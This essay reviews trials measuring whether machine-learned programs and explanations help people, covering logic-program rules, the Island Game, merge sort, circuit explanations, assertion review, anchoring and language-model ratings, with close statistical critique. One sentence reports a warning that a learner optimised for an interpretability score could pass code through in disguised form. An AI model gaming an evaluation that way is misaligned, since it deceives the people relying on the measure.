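The other three rules have the same form, but with q1 followed by q2, q2 followed by q2, and q2 followed by q1. Together, the rules mean that a pair is exothermic if a chain of two reactions leads from the first substance to the second. The examples contained good clues to this, because the five positive pairs include at least one case of each rule, and the negative pairs include single reactions, a chain of three, and a chain in the wrong direction.

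The researchers asked 22 randomly chosen students to work out the rule from the examples and then answer seven questions like those in the first trial. They then saw Metagol's rules and answered seven equivalent questions. The other 21 students first did an unrelated task, to equalise time and effort, then saw the rules and took the test once.

Only one of the 22 students found the correct rules. Twelve others tried and failed, and nine didn't write down a rule. One of the twelve wrote only the rule for q2 followed by q1, which covers two of the five positive examples. The researchers left the successful student out of the scores below.

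| Test | Students | Mean score out of 7 | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| After studying the examples alone | 21 | 1.76 | 2.07 |
| The same students after seeing the rules | 21 | 5.24 | 1.92 |
| Other students, shown the rules at once | 21 | 4.33 | 2.39 |

Within the first group, the effect is 5.24 − 1.76 = 3.48 marks, or about 50 percentage points. Between the groups, it is 4.33 − 1.76 = 2.57 marks, or about 37 points. The between-group figure is closer to the definition and safer, because the first group had already spent time on the facts and answered similar questions. The 95% confidence interval for the between-group effect, calculated from the standard deviations, is about 1.2 to 4.0 marks.

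The first group scored 0.91 marks higher than the second after both had seen the rules. This difference wasn't significant (p = 0.119), so it may be due to chance. It may also reflect practice, or people may understand an answer better after struggling with the problem. A third group that took the test twice without seeing the rules would have shown how much practice alone raises scores.

Leaving out the successful student makes the between-group effect slightly too large. Some students in the second group might also have found the rules if they had been asked to, but nobody could identify and remove them. Including the successful student, who got full marks on both tests, raises the mean from examples to 2.00 and lowers the between-group effect to 2.33.

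### A control group that scored below chance

The students' score of 1.76 is lower than the 3 marks expected from guessing, so something besides a lack of knowledge must have lowered it. One possibility is the "don't know" option, which earns no marks. Students who knew nothing, ticked "don't know" for about 40% of the questions and guessed the rest would average close to 1.76.

Wrong theories, even partly correct ones, could also have lowered the scores. The student who found one rule out of four is an example. If the questions were direct translations of the grandparent questions, someone who applied only that rule, and applied it perfectly, would wrongly answer "false" to three of the four true pairs and get both variable questions wrong. They would score 2 out of 7, which is less than they could expect from guessing.

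The low control score inflates the effect, because seeing the rules may have made students more willing to answer as well as better able to. If the control group had guessed whenever it was stuck and scored 3, the effect would be 2.24 marks within the group and 1.33 between groups. These figures are cautious because students who had seen the rules may also have ticked "don't know". The smaller effect is still unlikely to be due to chance, because a mean of 4.33 from 21 students is significantly above 3 (p ≈ 0.02).

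So the rules helped, but perhaps only about half as much as the raw scores suggest. Muggleton and colleagues call the result the first demonstration of ultra-strong machine learning. They conclude that some relational concepts are hard for people to discover but easy to understand once explained.

One concept is enough to show that such cases exist, but it is little evidence of how common they are, because the researchers created the difficulty by disguising a well-known concept.

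### A game in which explanations helped and harmed

Ai and colleagues looked for both benefit and harm using the Island Game, their disguised version of noughts and crosses. A learning system called MIPlain had produced rules for winning in one, two or three of the player's own moves. The rules rely on counting "pairs", meaning two marks by the same player in a line whose third square is empty. In noughts and crosses, the rules for X are as follows.

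- To win in one move, make the move that completes a line.
- To win in two, make a move that leaves X with exactly two pairs and O with none. O can block only one of them.
- To win in three, make a move that leaves X with exactly one pair, so that after O blocks it, X can win in two.

The main analysis compared two groups of 29 people recruited online. Everyone learned what a pair was and chose moves in 15 positions, five for each kind of win. During training, they chose between two moves in a series of positions and found out which was right. One group also received text and pictures, based on MIPlain's rules, that explained why the right move worked and the wrong one didn't. Everyone then chose moves in 15 more positions, which were rotated or mirrored versions of the first 15.

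The explanations made no significant difference to wins in one move. The explained and control groups started level on wins in two and three moves. After training, the explained group did better than the control group on wins in two moves (p = 0.028) but got worse on wins in three moves (p = 0.005).

A position from ordinary noughts and crosses shows how an explanation could do this. X has the top-left corner, O has the top-middle square, and it is X's turn. X can win in three moves by first taking the bottom-left corner. O must block the left column, and X then takes the centre to make two pairs. A player who remembers only "make one pair, then make two" might instead take the bottom-right corner, which also makes a pair. O blocks it by taking the centre. If she then takes the bottom-left corner, she has two pairs, but O completes the middle column and wins, even though she followed most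 of the explanation.

Ai and colleagues likewise attribute the harm to people learning only part of the strategy. That is plausible, but their evidence for the harm is incomplete. They define harm as scoring lower than the control group, while the p-value they report is for a fall in the performance of the group given explanations. This result supports harm only if the control group's performance didn't fall too.

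The evidence for a benefit is weaker than the p-value of 0.028 suggests. The trial compared three kinds of win, and a researcher might correct for this by multiplying the p-value by three, which would raise it to 0.084. Three earlier trials with ordinary noughts and crosses had found no consistent effect, and neither did a small sample of students playing the Island Game, with two in one group and seven in the other. The researchers also adjusted the English translation of the rules by hand, so the trial measured the combined effect of the rules, their wording and the pictures.

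### The cognitive window

Ai and colleagues explain the mixed results by what they call a cognitive window. Michie had described a similar "human window" in 1982, made up of programs that people can use because they need neither too much storage nor too much calculation. A table listing the best move in every position falls outside the window because nobody could memorise it, even though using it would require no calculation. The rule "try every possible continuation" is easy to remember, but in a complicated game it takes more calculation than a person can do.

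The cognitive window has two conditions:

1. E_ex < 0 if |S| > B(M(E),H)
2. E_ex ≤ 0 if Cog(M(E),x) ≥ CogP(E,M̄,φ,x)

The first condition is about learning the program. The hypothesis space S is the set of all programs of the same type and length that could be written with the available concepts, and |S| is its size. B is the size of the largest hypothesis space the group can handle. If |S| is greater than B, the explanation should harm the group's performance.

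The bound is

B = m^n × p^((1+j)n),

where m is the number of templates for rules, p is the number of predicates, j is the maximum number of conditions in a rule, and n is the number of rules that everyone in the group can comprehend. For the game, m = 4, p = 2 and j = 2, so each additional rule multiplies the space by 4 × 2³ = 32. A group that can manage two rules has a bound of 32², or 1,024. For a group that can manage four, the bound is about a million. The strategy for winning in three moves has seven rules when written out in full, which corresponds to a space of about 34 billion programs.

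Each rule multiplies the number of possible programs by the same amount, so the condition is met exactly when the program has more rules than the group can manage, and these large numbers add nothing to the comparison. It is also unclear why the number of possible programs should matter to people who have been given the right one. Ai and colleagues assume that people learn by searching through possible rules, but an explanation should make much of that search unnecessary.

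The second condition concerns Cog(M(E),x), the cognitive cost of answering question x by applying the learned program. The estimate is the number of symbols a computer handles while running the program. Finding one legal move on a nine-square board, for example, takes 34 symbols: 12 for the question, 21 for the answer and one for the signal of success.

CogP is the work needed to answer the same question with a program that uses as few basic concepts as possible. M̄ is a system that learns such a program, and φ is the set of concepts available to it. In the game, this program contains only the rules for legal moves and for winning, so it has to look ahead. Counting pairs avoids some of this work. If the learned program doesn't reduce the work in this way, the explanation shouldn't help.

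| Win | Rules written out | Condition met | Predicted effect | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In one move | 1 | Second: no saving | No benefit | None |
| In two moves | 2 | Neither | Benefit possible | Benefit |
| In three moves | 7 | First: too many rules | Harm | Harm |

All three results fit, but this is a weak test. Ai and colleagues based the limits, two rules for the online group and four for the students, on what people in the same experiment wrote about their strategies. They then used those limits to explain why the same strategy had done harm. A stronger test would fix the limit n for a group in advance and predict which of several new programs would harm that group.

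The first row also has a simpler explanation. The advice for winning in one move is to make the winning move, which anyone who knows the rules already knows to do.

Kohler and colleagues also used the size of policies and the computation needed to run them to score policies without having people read them. The cognitive window has the advantage that trials can disprove its predictions about people. If its limits held up in new trials, a learning system could discard programs that are too long or save no effort, without anyone having to read them.

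### Teaching the parts in a different order

A program that is too long to take in at once might still help people who learn it in parts. Ai and colleagues tested whether the order of the parts matters, using merge sort, a method that repeatedly combines short sorted lists into longer ones. To merge two sorted lists, you compare their first items, move the smaller one to a new list and repeat. Given 4, 6, 5, 2, 3, 1, merge sort first produces the lists (4, 6), (2, 5) and (1, 3). It then merges the first two into (2, 4, 5, 6) and merges that with (1, 3).

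The researchers disguised the numbers as fruits of unknown weight, which people could compare two at a time on a balance. Some participants practised merging before sorting, and the others practised sorting first. In each group, about half saw explanations of merging based on rules that a learning system had produced. Nobody saw an explanation of sorting, and everyone took the sorting test last.

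The analysis included only the 79 of 124 online recruits whose scores on a reasoning test were within one standard deviation of the mean, which left 19 or 20 people in each of the four groups. The sorting score was based on the rank correlation between a person's order and the correct one, so someone who misplaced one fruit still got partial credit. A negative correlation counted as a positive one half its size, in case the person had sorted in the wrong direction. As a result, someone who arranged six fruits at random could expect a score of about 0.27.

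People who practised merging first did significantly better on the sorting test (F = 10.4, p = 0.001). Explanations from the learned program had no significant effect on merging or sorting, whichever people practised first.

Ai and colleagues attribute the benefit to a smaller hypothesis space. When merging is available as a building block, the learned sorting program has three rules and uses eight predicates, compared with five rules and six predicates without it. Their measure multiplies the number of rules by the logarithm of the number of predicates, which gives 3 × ln 8 ≈ 6.2 with merging and 5 × ln 6 ≈ 9.0 without. The argument for predicate invention is similar, since a helper predicate adds a name but reduces the number of rules.

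Memory could also explain the result. People who practised merging first took the sorting test right after practising sorting, while the others worked on merging in between. Ai and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't fully eliminate such effects. The comparison would have been fairer if everyone had done an unrelated task between practice and the test.

They also count the lack of benefit for merging as support for the cognitive window, because the learned rules took no less effort to apply than the simplest way to merge. But a non-significant result with about 40 people in each group is weak evidence of no effect, and the explanations might have helped a little.

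### Did people rediscover merge sort?

The researchers also compared the order in which people weighed the fruits with the steps of 24 versions of known sorting algorithms. For each group, they highlighted the method whose use increased most between practice and the test.

| Group | Method | Share of questions, practice → test | People who used it at least once, practice → test |
|---|---|---|---|
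| Merging first, explanations | Quick sort | 17.5% → 23.8% | 7 → 13 of 20 |
| Merging first, no explanations | Merge sort | 2.5% → 10.0% | 2 → 9 of 20 |
| Sorting first, explanations | Dictionary sort | 5.0% → 13.8% | 4 → 10 of 20 |
| Sorting first, no explanations | Insertion sort | 18.4% → 24.3% | 7 → 18 of 19 |

Quick sort divides the items into those lighter and those heavier than a chosen one, then sorts each part. Insertion sort puts each item into its place among those already sorted. Dictionary sort does the same, but finds the place by repeatedly halving the range. Ai and colleagues report significant increases in the number of people using each method except dictionary sort. They describe the use of quick sort and merge sort as people without a programming background rediscovering efficient methods.

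The number of people who used quick sort at least once exaggerates the change, because the practice had four sorting questions and the test had eight. Someone with a constant 17.5% chance of using quick sort on each question would use it at least once in about 54% of sets of four, but in 79% of sets of eight. The share of questions on which people used quick sort is a fairer comparison, and it rose by only about six percentage points.

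The increase in merge sort is more convincing, since its share of questions quadrupled. These participants may have worked out how to turn merging into a way of sorting, which would be a real achievement for a beginner. But they had just practised merging, the researchers had told them to look for a connection between the two tasks, and some of the fruit sequences favoured merge sort.

The machine's explanations don't seem to have contributed to this. Among people who practised merging first, those with explanations used merge sort on 2.5% of the test questions, compared with 10% for those without.

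### Benefit without understanding

People can benefit from a program without understanding much of it. A student in the chemistry experiment could go through the four rules one at a time, look for matching facts and answer correctly without noticing that the rules just mean "two reactions in a row". Requiring people to answer without looking at the program makes this harder, though they could still memorise the rules. Muggleton and colleagues included that requirement in their definition of comprehensibility but not in the two definitions they used to compare learning with and without the machine.

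The written answers in the Island Game give some idea of how often people could explain their moves. Fifteen of the online participants who had received explanations described their strategies for selected moves. They gave 37 descriptions for wins in two moves. Nineteen of those moves were correct, but Ai and colleagues rated only two of the 19 accompanying descriptions as high quality.

The other 17 weren't necessarily following the rules by rote. To get a high rating, a description usually had to cover every relevant condition clearly and in the order the program checked them. One of the researchers' examples of a low-quality answer mentions both stopping the opponent and getting two attacks, which is most of the idea. The researchers also preferred to ask about moves that people had got wrong or taken a long time over. But the gap is too large to treat better play as proof that people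 could explain the strategy.

Description quality matched performance more closely for wins in one move. Across the two online groups, people had chosen correctly in 16 of the 17 cases with a high-quality description, compared with 12 of the 35 with a low-quality one.

### Understanding without benefit

A program can also be clear and have no effect, like the advice to make the winning move. A clear program can even make people worse at the task if it is wrong. CIGOL's best chess theory, for example, was 91% accurate. If people who studied only the examples could reach 95%, people who always followed the theory would do worse, and the explanatory effect would be about −4 percentage points.

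If Ai and colleagues are right, the harm in the Island Game had a different cause, because MIPlain's strategy was sound and people had learned only part of it. More practice might have turned that harm into a benefit, whereas practising a faulty theory would only make people follow its mistakes more reliably. The explanatory effect is negative in both cases, so a designer can't tell from it whether to improve the teaching or the program.

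Scoring people's answers against both the program's output and the truth would help to distinguish a faulty program from a poor understanding of it. People who fully understood a faulty program would lose marks only against the truth, while people who remembered half of a sound program would do badly on both comparisons.

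## Can ratings by readers or language models replace a test?

A trial like the chemistry experiment needs questions, an answer key, a control group and dozens of volunteers. Asking readers how well they understood a program, or asking a language model how clear the program is, takes much less work and produces a rating in minutes. But the rating is useful only if it rises and falls with what people can do.

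People often misjudge their own understanding. In the Java trial by Scalabrino and colleagues, participants first said whether they understood a method, then answered three questions about it. *On Behavioral Alignment of Model-Code and Human-Code Understandability via Behavioral Proxies* (Rong, Yadavally and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 19.3% of cases, bachelor's students claimed to understand a method but answered at most one question correctly. Each question had four options, so someone guessing on all three would get at most one right about 84% of the time.

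### Confidence and calibration

Calibration is how closely people's confidence matches how often they are right. If a well-calibrated person is 80% sure of each of fifty answers, about forty should be correct. In this invented example, three readers each answer ten multiple-choice questions about a program.

| Reader | Stated confidence | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Hal | 90% on all ten | 6 |
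| Ida | 60% on all ten | 6 |
| Jon | 80% on five, 40% on the other five | 4 of the first five, 2 of the others |

Hal is overconfident by 30 percentage points. Ida is perfectly calibrated, but her ratings don't help anyone find her four mistakes, because she is equally sure of every answer. Jon is calibrated too, and his ratings are informative. Rechecking the five answers he was less sure of would find three of his four mistakes, compared with an average of two for five random answers.

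Self-ratings can't replace a test when people feel as sure when they are wrong as when they are right. Overconfidence alone wouldn't make the ratings useless. If everyone overstated their accuracy by 30 points on every program, their average ratings would still rank the programs correctly.

### Programmers who judged assertions

*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026) found this pattern. An assertion is a condition that a program's output must satisfy, and the computer reports an error if it doesn't. Assertions are short and purely logical, like the rules in a logic program. Some researchers hope that programmers can review assertions written by a language model instead of reading all the code.

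One function in the trial takes two lists and returns the elements they have in common, sorted and without duplicates. An incorrect assertion for it looks like this, with the lists called `a` and `b` and the output called `ret`:

```
assert ret == sorted([v for v in a if v in b and ret.count(v) == 1])
```

Suppose `a` is [1,1,2] and `b` is [1,4]. The function correctly returns [1], but the assertion keeps both copies of 1 from `a`, compares [1] with [1,1], and wrongly reports an error. Only 10% of the participants who saw this assertion recognised that it was wrong, while 92% of those who saw a correct assertion for the same function accepted it. This was the largest gap for any function in the trial.

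The researchers used 26 Python functions, each with one correct and one incorrect assertion. The 86 participants, about two thirds of them professional developers, each judged ten assertions and rated their confidence from 0 to 5. They accurately judged 73.9% of the correct assertions but only 49.0% of the incorrect ones.

Participants had some ability to tell correct assertions from incorrect ones, even though their 49% accuracy on the incorrect ones was close to chance. They accepted 74% of the correct assertions and 51% of the incorrect ones, whereas people who accepted assertions at random would accept both kinds equally often. Participants were more accurate on correct assertions partly because they tended to accept whatever was on the screen. That tendency makes sense for people who expect most assertions to be correct, but in this trial half of them were incorrect.

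Such a review would have little effect even if most assertions were correct. If 10% were wrong and people accepted assertions at the same rates as in the trial, about 7% of the accepted assertions would still be wrong.

Participants' confidence ratings didn't help identify their mistakes. The average rating was between 3.98 and 4.14 out of 5 whether the assertion was correct or incorrect, and whether the participant judged it rightly or wrongly. The title's claim that participants were overconfident is harder to establish, because a rating of 4 needn't mean "80% sure". If it did, they were overconfident by almost 20 percentage points, since about 61% of their judgments were right.

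The time participants took was slightly more informative. Those who caught an incorrect assertion took 123 seconds on average, compared with 97 seconds for those who wrongly accepted one. Participants also rated how completely each assertion described the function. For correct assertions, these ratings correlated at 0.18 with a separate measure of how many bugs the assertion would catch. So ratings can contain some information, but in this case very little.

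### Comments that raise confidence

Most of the assertions came with a comment explaining them in plain English. Even comments that matched the assertion exactly didn't significantly improve accuracy compared with no comment, although people took about 20 seconds longer when they had one. The researchers had predicted that comments would help, depending on their quality.

Incomplete comments harmed participants' judgments the most. For example, a comment on the correct assertion for the list function might mention sorting but not the ban on duplicates. Participants judged 54.3% of assertions accurately with incomplete comments, compared with 62.7% without a comment, yet their average confidence was higher (4.25 compared with 3.99, p = 0.005). A researcher who relied on self-ratings would have concluded that the incomplete comments improved understanding.

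The evidence that confidence rose is stronger than the evidence that accuracy fell. Accuracy with incomplete comments was significantly lower only when compared with exact comments (p = 0.037), and the researchers didn't correct for comparing several kinds of comment. Multiplying the p-value by three, for the three kinds of flawed comment, would raise it to 0.11. The paper reports no significant drop for incorrect comments.

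The functions were short, and the assertions came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now old. Kaufman and colleagues argue that this matters little because they were testing people. Newer models probably write fewer incorrect assertions, but people may find the remaining mistakes harder to spot.

### Ratings that follow a displayed number

Other information on the screen can shift ratings too. Anchoring is people's tendency to stay close to a number they have just seen, even if it is irrelevant. *The Mind Is a Powerful Place* (Wyrich, Preikschat and colleagues, 2020) tested whether anchoring affects ratings of code.

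Researchers gave 43 software engineering students the same three Java methods. Next to each method, they showed an "understandability" value they had made up, from 0 (very easy) to 10 (very hard). One randomly chosen group always saw a 4 and the other always saw an 8. For each method, the students worked out what it would return for five inputs and what it should return according to its documentation. Then they rated how hard the method was to understand, on the same scale.

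| Displayed value | Students | Mean rating per method | Mean performance (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20 | 5.1 | 0.37 |
| 8 | 23 | 6.9 | 0.37 |

The invented values shown to the students differed by 4 points, and the students' ratings differed by 1.8, nearly half as much. This effect was large (1.29 standard deviations), and chance alone would very rarely produce a difference that big (p = 0.0001). Performance, which combined speed and correctness, was the same in both groups. But with so few students, the 95% confidence interval for performance ranges from about 0.6 standard deviations in one group's favour to 0.6 in the other's, so the invented values may have had a moderate effect on performance that the trial missed.

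The researchers gave the students reasons to trust the number. They first showed it on an easy example, where it was 1, and a hard example, where it was 9, and told anyone who asked that experts had developed it. A less prominent number might have a smaller effect, but many developers see similar numbers in their tools every day and have just as little reason to doubt them.

Anchoring could also make a poor text measure look valid. If developers see a program's Cognitive Complexity before they rate how hard the program is, their ratings will correlate with it even if the measure has nothing to do with understanding. Wyrich and colleagues therefore advise researchers not to use ratings unless they can hide such cues from participants. Even a remark in the instructions about the code's complexity might influence them.

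### Explanations that language models rated highly

Researchers can get ratings from language models without recruiting anyone. The 2025 trial by Ai and colleagues is especially useful because they collected such ratings and also tested whether people learned anything. They wanted to teach people how to find a fault in an electrical circuit with as few tests as possible, and they produced their explanations in five steps.

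1. An ILP system called Hopper learned five logic programs from example circuits. The first defined an invented predicate for whether all the power from one gate passes through another on its way to the lightbulb. The later programs used this predicate to divide the gates into two groups for each possible test, and to find the test that divided them most evenly.
2. Two language models specialised in code translated each program into plain English.
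3. A third language model combined the translations into one explanation and gave the predicates everyday names, such as "Circuit Divider".
4. Three language models rated each explanation from 1 to 10. Their instructions mentioned helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, and included an answer written by experts for comparison.
5. The researchers checked the top quarter of the explanations by hand and chose one for each of three training tasks.

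In over 6,000 ratings, the models scored explanations produced this way above most of those that a single language model wrote directly. They also scored these explanations above the hand-written templates from the Island Game and merge sort trials. That comparison put the templates at a disadvantage, because people in the earlier trials saw them with pictures, while the models apparently rated only the text.

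High ratings didn't guarantee that an explanation was correct. One explanation advised people to count the gates before and after each test point and choose the point that divided them most evenly. This works if the gates are in a single line, but can fail if the circuit branches. The three models gave this explanation 8, 6 and 9 out of 10. For the second task, the researchers had to reject other highly rated explanations because they ignored the circuit's structure.

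The explanation they chose for that task also seems to contain a mistake. Suppose gates 1 and 2 both supply gate 3, which powers the lightbulb only if it receives power from both, and exactly one gate is faulty. If adding power to the cable between gates 1 and 3 turns the light on, gate 1 must be faulty and gate 3 must be working. But according to the explanation, a gate is certain to be working only if all its power comes from the test point. Since gate 3 also gets power from gate 2, a reader following the explanation literally would still suspect gate 3.

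### What people learned from them

Ai and colleagues recruited 150 people online and analysed the results of 144, excluding six who averaged more than two minutes per question. Everyone practised on circuits and saw which of their answers were right. A control group of 40 received no explanations, 62 people read explanations written by language models, and 42 read short explanations written by experts. Both groups with explanations also saw helpful highlights in the diagrams.

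Everyone then chose the first test to perform in each of 15 new problems. Five were about circuits, five about finding a clog in a network of water pipes, and five about finding a number in an ordered list. The same strategy works for all three kinds of problem.

The groups didn't differ significantly on circuits (p = 0.32), water pipes (p = 0.85) or lists (p = 0.41), so the machine-written explanations had no detectable explanatory effect. With groups of 40 and 62, the trial had about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.57 standard deviations, so it could easily have missed a small benefit.

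The researchers then looked at the 56 people who had done best on their first problem. Among them, those with expert explanations did better on circuits than the control group (p = 0.046) and better than those with machine-written explanations (p = 0.038). Both differences were about one standard deviation. Those with machine-written explanations did not do significantly better than the control group (p = 0.75).

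This finding is exploratory, and there are two reasons for caution. If the 56 strong starters were split across the groups in the same proportions as the other participants, only about 16 were in the control group and about 16 received expert explanations. Participants may also have been given the first problem after the training, in which case the explanations could have affected who counted as a strong starter.

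In the other two domains, the researchers found an advantage for expert explanations only in narrower groups. These were strong starters who had spent longer reading, on lists, and strong starters who had read quickly, on difficult water-pipe problems. With so many ways to divide the participants, some such differences are likely to appear by chance.

Ai and colleagues suggest that the machine-written explanations were too long and complex for the task, and that the models' rating criteria didn't penalise this. For the third task, the experts used 38 words to tell people to choose the test whose smaller group is as large as possible. The machine-written version used over 300 words to give the same advice and introduced four named strategies. A model that rates explanations on depth and detail could well score it higher.

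Length is a plausible cause, but the trial can't separate its effect from those of other differences, such as the apparent mistake in the second explanation. Giving some people a shortened version of the machine-written text would test the effect of length directly.

The researchers also conclude that ratings by language models don't predict how much people learn. The trial supports this less directly than it seems, because the paper used the expert explanations for circuits as reference answers and doesn't report how the models would have rated them. To show that the ratings put explanations in the wrong order, the researchers would have needed ratings of both kinds of explanation, or a group of people who learned from explanations with low ratings. The trial does show that an explanation with a high rating won't necessarily help.

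### Rebuilding a program from its description

A language model can also take something closer to a test. Bashir, Bowling and Lelis (2023), in *Assessing the Interpretability of Programmatic Policies with Large Language Models*, proposed the LINT score, which measures how much of a program's behaviour survives a translation into plain English and back. It uses the language model GPT-4 in three roles. The explainer describes the program without programming jargon, the verifier checks the description for jargon, and the reconstructor writes a new program from the description alone. The score for n programs is

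LINT = (1/n) × Σ B(π, π′),

where π is an original program, π′ is the rebuilt one, and B measures how similarly they behave, from 0 to 1. The reconstructor gets five attempts and only the best one counts.

The family programs suggest why this might work. A model that recognises the grandparent program can describe it in one sentence, and another model can rebuild the program from that sentence. A program that matches no familiar concept needs a long description, which is easier to get wrong.

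Bashir and colleagues tested the score on programs they expected to be clear or unclear. They first used ten ordinary C programs, for tasks such as sorting or calculating factorials, and obfuscated programs that did the same tasks and had won a contest for unreadable code. GPT-4 rebuilt all the ordinary programs and none of the obfuscated ones.

They also used 20 policies that a learning system had produced for a strategy game, and added lines to them that didn't affect what the policies did. The middle column of the table shows how often the rebuilt policy chose the same action as the original.

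| Version of the policies | Same action | After adjusting for chance |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.5% | 79% |
| With 10 useless lines | 86.6% | 50% |
| With 23 useless lines | 73.2% | 0% |

The right-hand column adjusts for the similarity between policies for this game, much as the earlier correction adjusted for guessing. A different policy picked at random from the same 20 would choose the same action 73.3% of the time, so a score of 73.2% means the description conveyed almost nothing specific about the policy.

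The scores fall in the expected order, but the test is easy. Counting symbols would also have ranked these versions correctly, because useless lines make a program longer, even though symbol counts poorly predicted which family programs people understood. A harder test would compare two reasonable versions of a program, such as great-grandparent with and without p1. No human readers took part, and Bashir and colleagues say that user studies should remain the gold standard.

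Taking the best of five attempts also inflates the score. If each attempt had a 20% chance of success, at least one of the five would succeed 67% of the time.

The reconstructor may also draw on more than the description. In the paper's main example, the original policy trains worker units in the direction "Up" and light units in the direction "Left". The printed description mentions neither direction, but the rebuilt policy has both. This could be luck, or the model may have learned what such policies usually look like. Still, much of the score seems to depend on the description. When GPT-4 wrote policies for the same map without a description, they matched the originals' wins, draws and losses in 42% of games, compared with 84% for policies rebuilt from descriptions.

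Bashir and colleagues acknowledge that a language model may draw on knowledge that the intended readers lack, for instance about strategy games, and so may overstate how clear a program is to beginners. They also warn against training a learning system to maximise the score, because the explainer might then learn to pass on the code in a disguised form.

### Comparing language models with human readers

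Rong and colleagues found this mismatch in knowledge when they gave language models the comprehension questions from the trial by Scalabrino and colleagues. The methods the models understood most closely matched those professional developers understood, and less closely matched those students understood. Telling a model to answer as a student didn't reliably help. The models may therefore be least useful for predicting how well beginners will understand a program.

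To avoid writing questions for every new program, the researchers also had a model summarise the same code several times. They took agreement among the summaries as a sign that the model understood the code. But sometimes the summaries agreed and were all wrong, much as a person can be confident in a mistaken understanding. Having a second model check the summaries reduced this problem.

Direct ratings have further weaknesses. *Measuring how changes in code readability attributes affect code quality evaluation* (2025) reports that models' ratings of the same code varied between runs in 9% to 15% of cases. *Can LLMs Replace Human Evaluators?* (2025) describes a code summary that a model gave 5 out of 5 for readability, while people gave it 2.75 overall because it was far too detailed. This fits Ai and colleagues' suggestion that models favour detail more than readers do. The paper is still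 optimistic about replacing human evaluators in some tasks, but *Evaluating LLM-Generated Code* (2026) points out that the earlier paper's human scores came from only two people.

Language models seem better at comparing programs than at scoring them one at a time. *From Absolute to Relative Code Comprehensibility Prediction* (2025) tested several kinds of model, including two language models, on Scalabrino and colleagues' data. Predicting a score for each piece of code worked less well than predicting which of two pieces people would understand better.

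In *Back to the Future*, Wang and Barr (2026) made code harder to read in 13 ways and checked whether automatic ratings fell. The best language model, GPT-6.1 Sol, rated the altered version lower in about 95% of Java cases and 93% of Python cases. But detecting deliberate damage is easier than choosing between two sensible programs.

Wang and Barr's own model uses language models only to measure how predictable and coherent the code is, and combines this with simple counts such as the length of the longest line. Across 1,100 pieces of code, its predictions had an average correlation of 0.63 with people's readability ratings, compared with 0.54 for the best alternative. But a model that predicts ratings well may not predict test scores, because even a perfect imitation of people's ratings would reproduce their overconfidence.

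Another approach is to have a model predict readers' answers, including their mistakes. For the grandparent program, the model should predict that some readers will make Ben's mistake and take p to mean "grandfather". Lehmen, Wyrich and colleagues (2026) tested this approach in *Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition*. They used Centaur, a version of the language model Llama 3.1 trained further on people's responses in 160 psychology experiments.

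Centaur predicted responses in nine earlier studies of code comprehension better than the original Llama 3.1 did, although its extra training covered much simpler tasks. It also relied less on participants' previous answers and benefited more from information about the task, which suggests that it had learned more than how people tend to fill in questionnaires. However, it could still be too inaccurate to replace readers. About half of the 25,554 responses were readability ratings, and predicting those ratings well wouldn't show that Centaur can predict who will answer a comprehension question correctly.

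## What do these measures show for code written by language models?

Most trials so far gave people short programs they had never seen. Programmers now often read code they have asked a language model to write. The model doesn't learn this code from examples of the task, as an ILP system would, but people still need to understand it to check or change it.

Code written by language models is usually much longer than the family programs. Students in one trial ended up with about 125 lines of JavaScript for a simple board game. A test can cover only parts of a program that long, so the score depends on which parts the researchers choose.

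The reader also knows more in advance. Someone who asks for a method that calculates grades knows its purpose, and the model will probably name it something like `calculateGrade`. Asking people to name the program was informative for the family relations, but we would learn almost nothing from it here. The reader may still not know whether the code does what she asked for.

People who wrote or prompted for a program may answer questions about it by recalling what they typed earlier, without working out what the code does. Each person also has a different program, so researchers need either separate questions for each program or a task that suits any program.

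### Finding planted errors

Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, used a task of the second kind, planting errors in participants' code and asking them to find the errors. The 35 participants were students, academic staff and professional developers who knew at least basic Java. They received three small problems: removing the last line break from a text, converting a percentage into a grade, and calculating an invoice.

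Each person solved one problem alone, solved another with a chat model, and only read the description of the third. The researchers varied the order and which problem went with which condition. They didn't mention the error search in advance, because knowing about it might have led people to study their code unusually closely. Participants had to revise any solution that failed the researchers' tests. Programming took about 14.5 minutes on average with the model and nearly 25 minutes without it.

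An experimenter then planted four errors in each of a participant's two solutions, and five in a ready-made solution to the third problem so that participants couldn't assume every program had the same number. An error might change `percent >= 50` to `percent >= 51`, or a plus to a minus. Participants could see the problem description but couldn't run the code.

| | Self-written code | Code produced with the model | Unseen code |
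|---|---|---|---|
| Share of errors found | 88.5% | 80% | 66.9% |
| Average time until submission | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |
| Wrong markings | 3 of 127 | 4 of 116 | 17 of 134 |
| Seconds per error, plain average | 37.1 | 60.4 | 108.5 |
| Seconds per error, modelled | 32.5 | 41.6 | 87.2 |

The modelled figures adjust for the problem, the order and the participants' experience. They also use the logarithm of the time, which makes them lower than the plain averages.

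People took about 2.7 times as long per error in unseen code as in code they had written themselves, far too large a difference to be due to chance. The difference between self-written code and code produced with the model is less certain. People needed 22% less time per error in self-written code (p = 0.043), but the 95% confidence interval runs from 1% to 38%. The difference in the share of errors found amounts to 12 errors among 35 people.

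Working with the model still gave people some understanding of the code, since they took only about half as long per error as in unseen code. The ready-made solutions to the grade and invoice problems also came from a language model, so the comparison is mostly between generated code that people had and hadn't worked with.

### Problems with seconds per error

Seconds per error is the time a person takes before submitting, divided by the number of planted errors found. Like other measures that combine time and accuracy, it can reward haste. It is also undefined for people who find no errors, so Oertel and colleagues gave them their total time, as if they had found one. The following example uses two invented readers, each looking for four errors.

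| Reader | Time | Errors found | Seconds per error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim | 60 s | 0 | 60 |
| Leo | 150 s | 2 | 75 |

Lower figures are supposed to mean better understanding. But Kim, who gave up after a minute, gets a better result than Leo, who found half of the errors. The formula also doesn't penalize marking correct lines as errors, so someone who quickly marked every line would do very well.

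These faults probably didn't produce the main result. Participants missed only 16 errors in self-written code, so at most four people can have found no errors in it. By the same calculation, the maximum is seven for code produced with the model and 11 for unseen code. If some people gave up quickly and got misleadingly good results, they were more likely to be in the conditions that came out worse, so the real differences may be larger.

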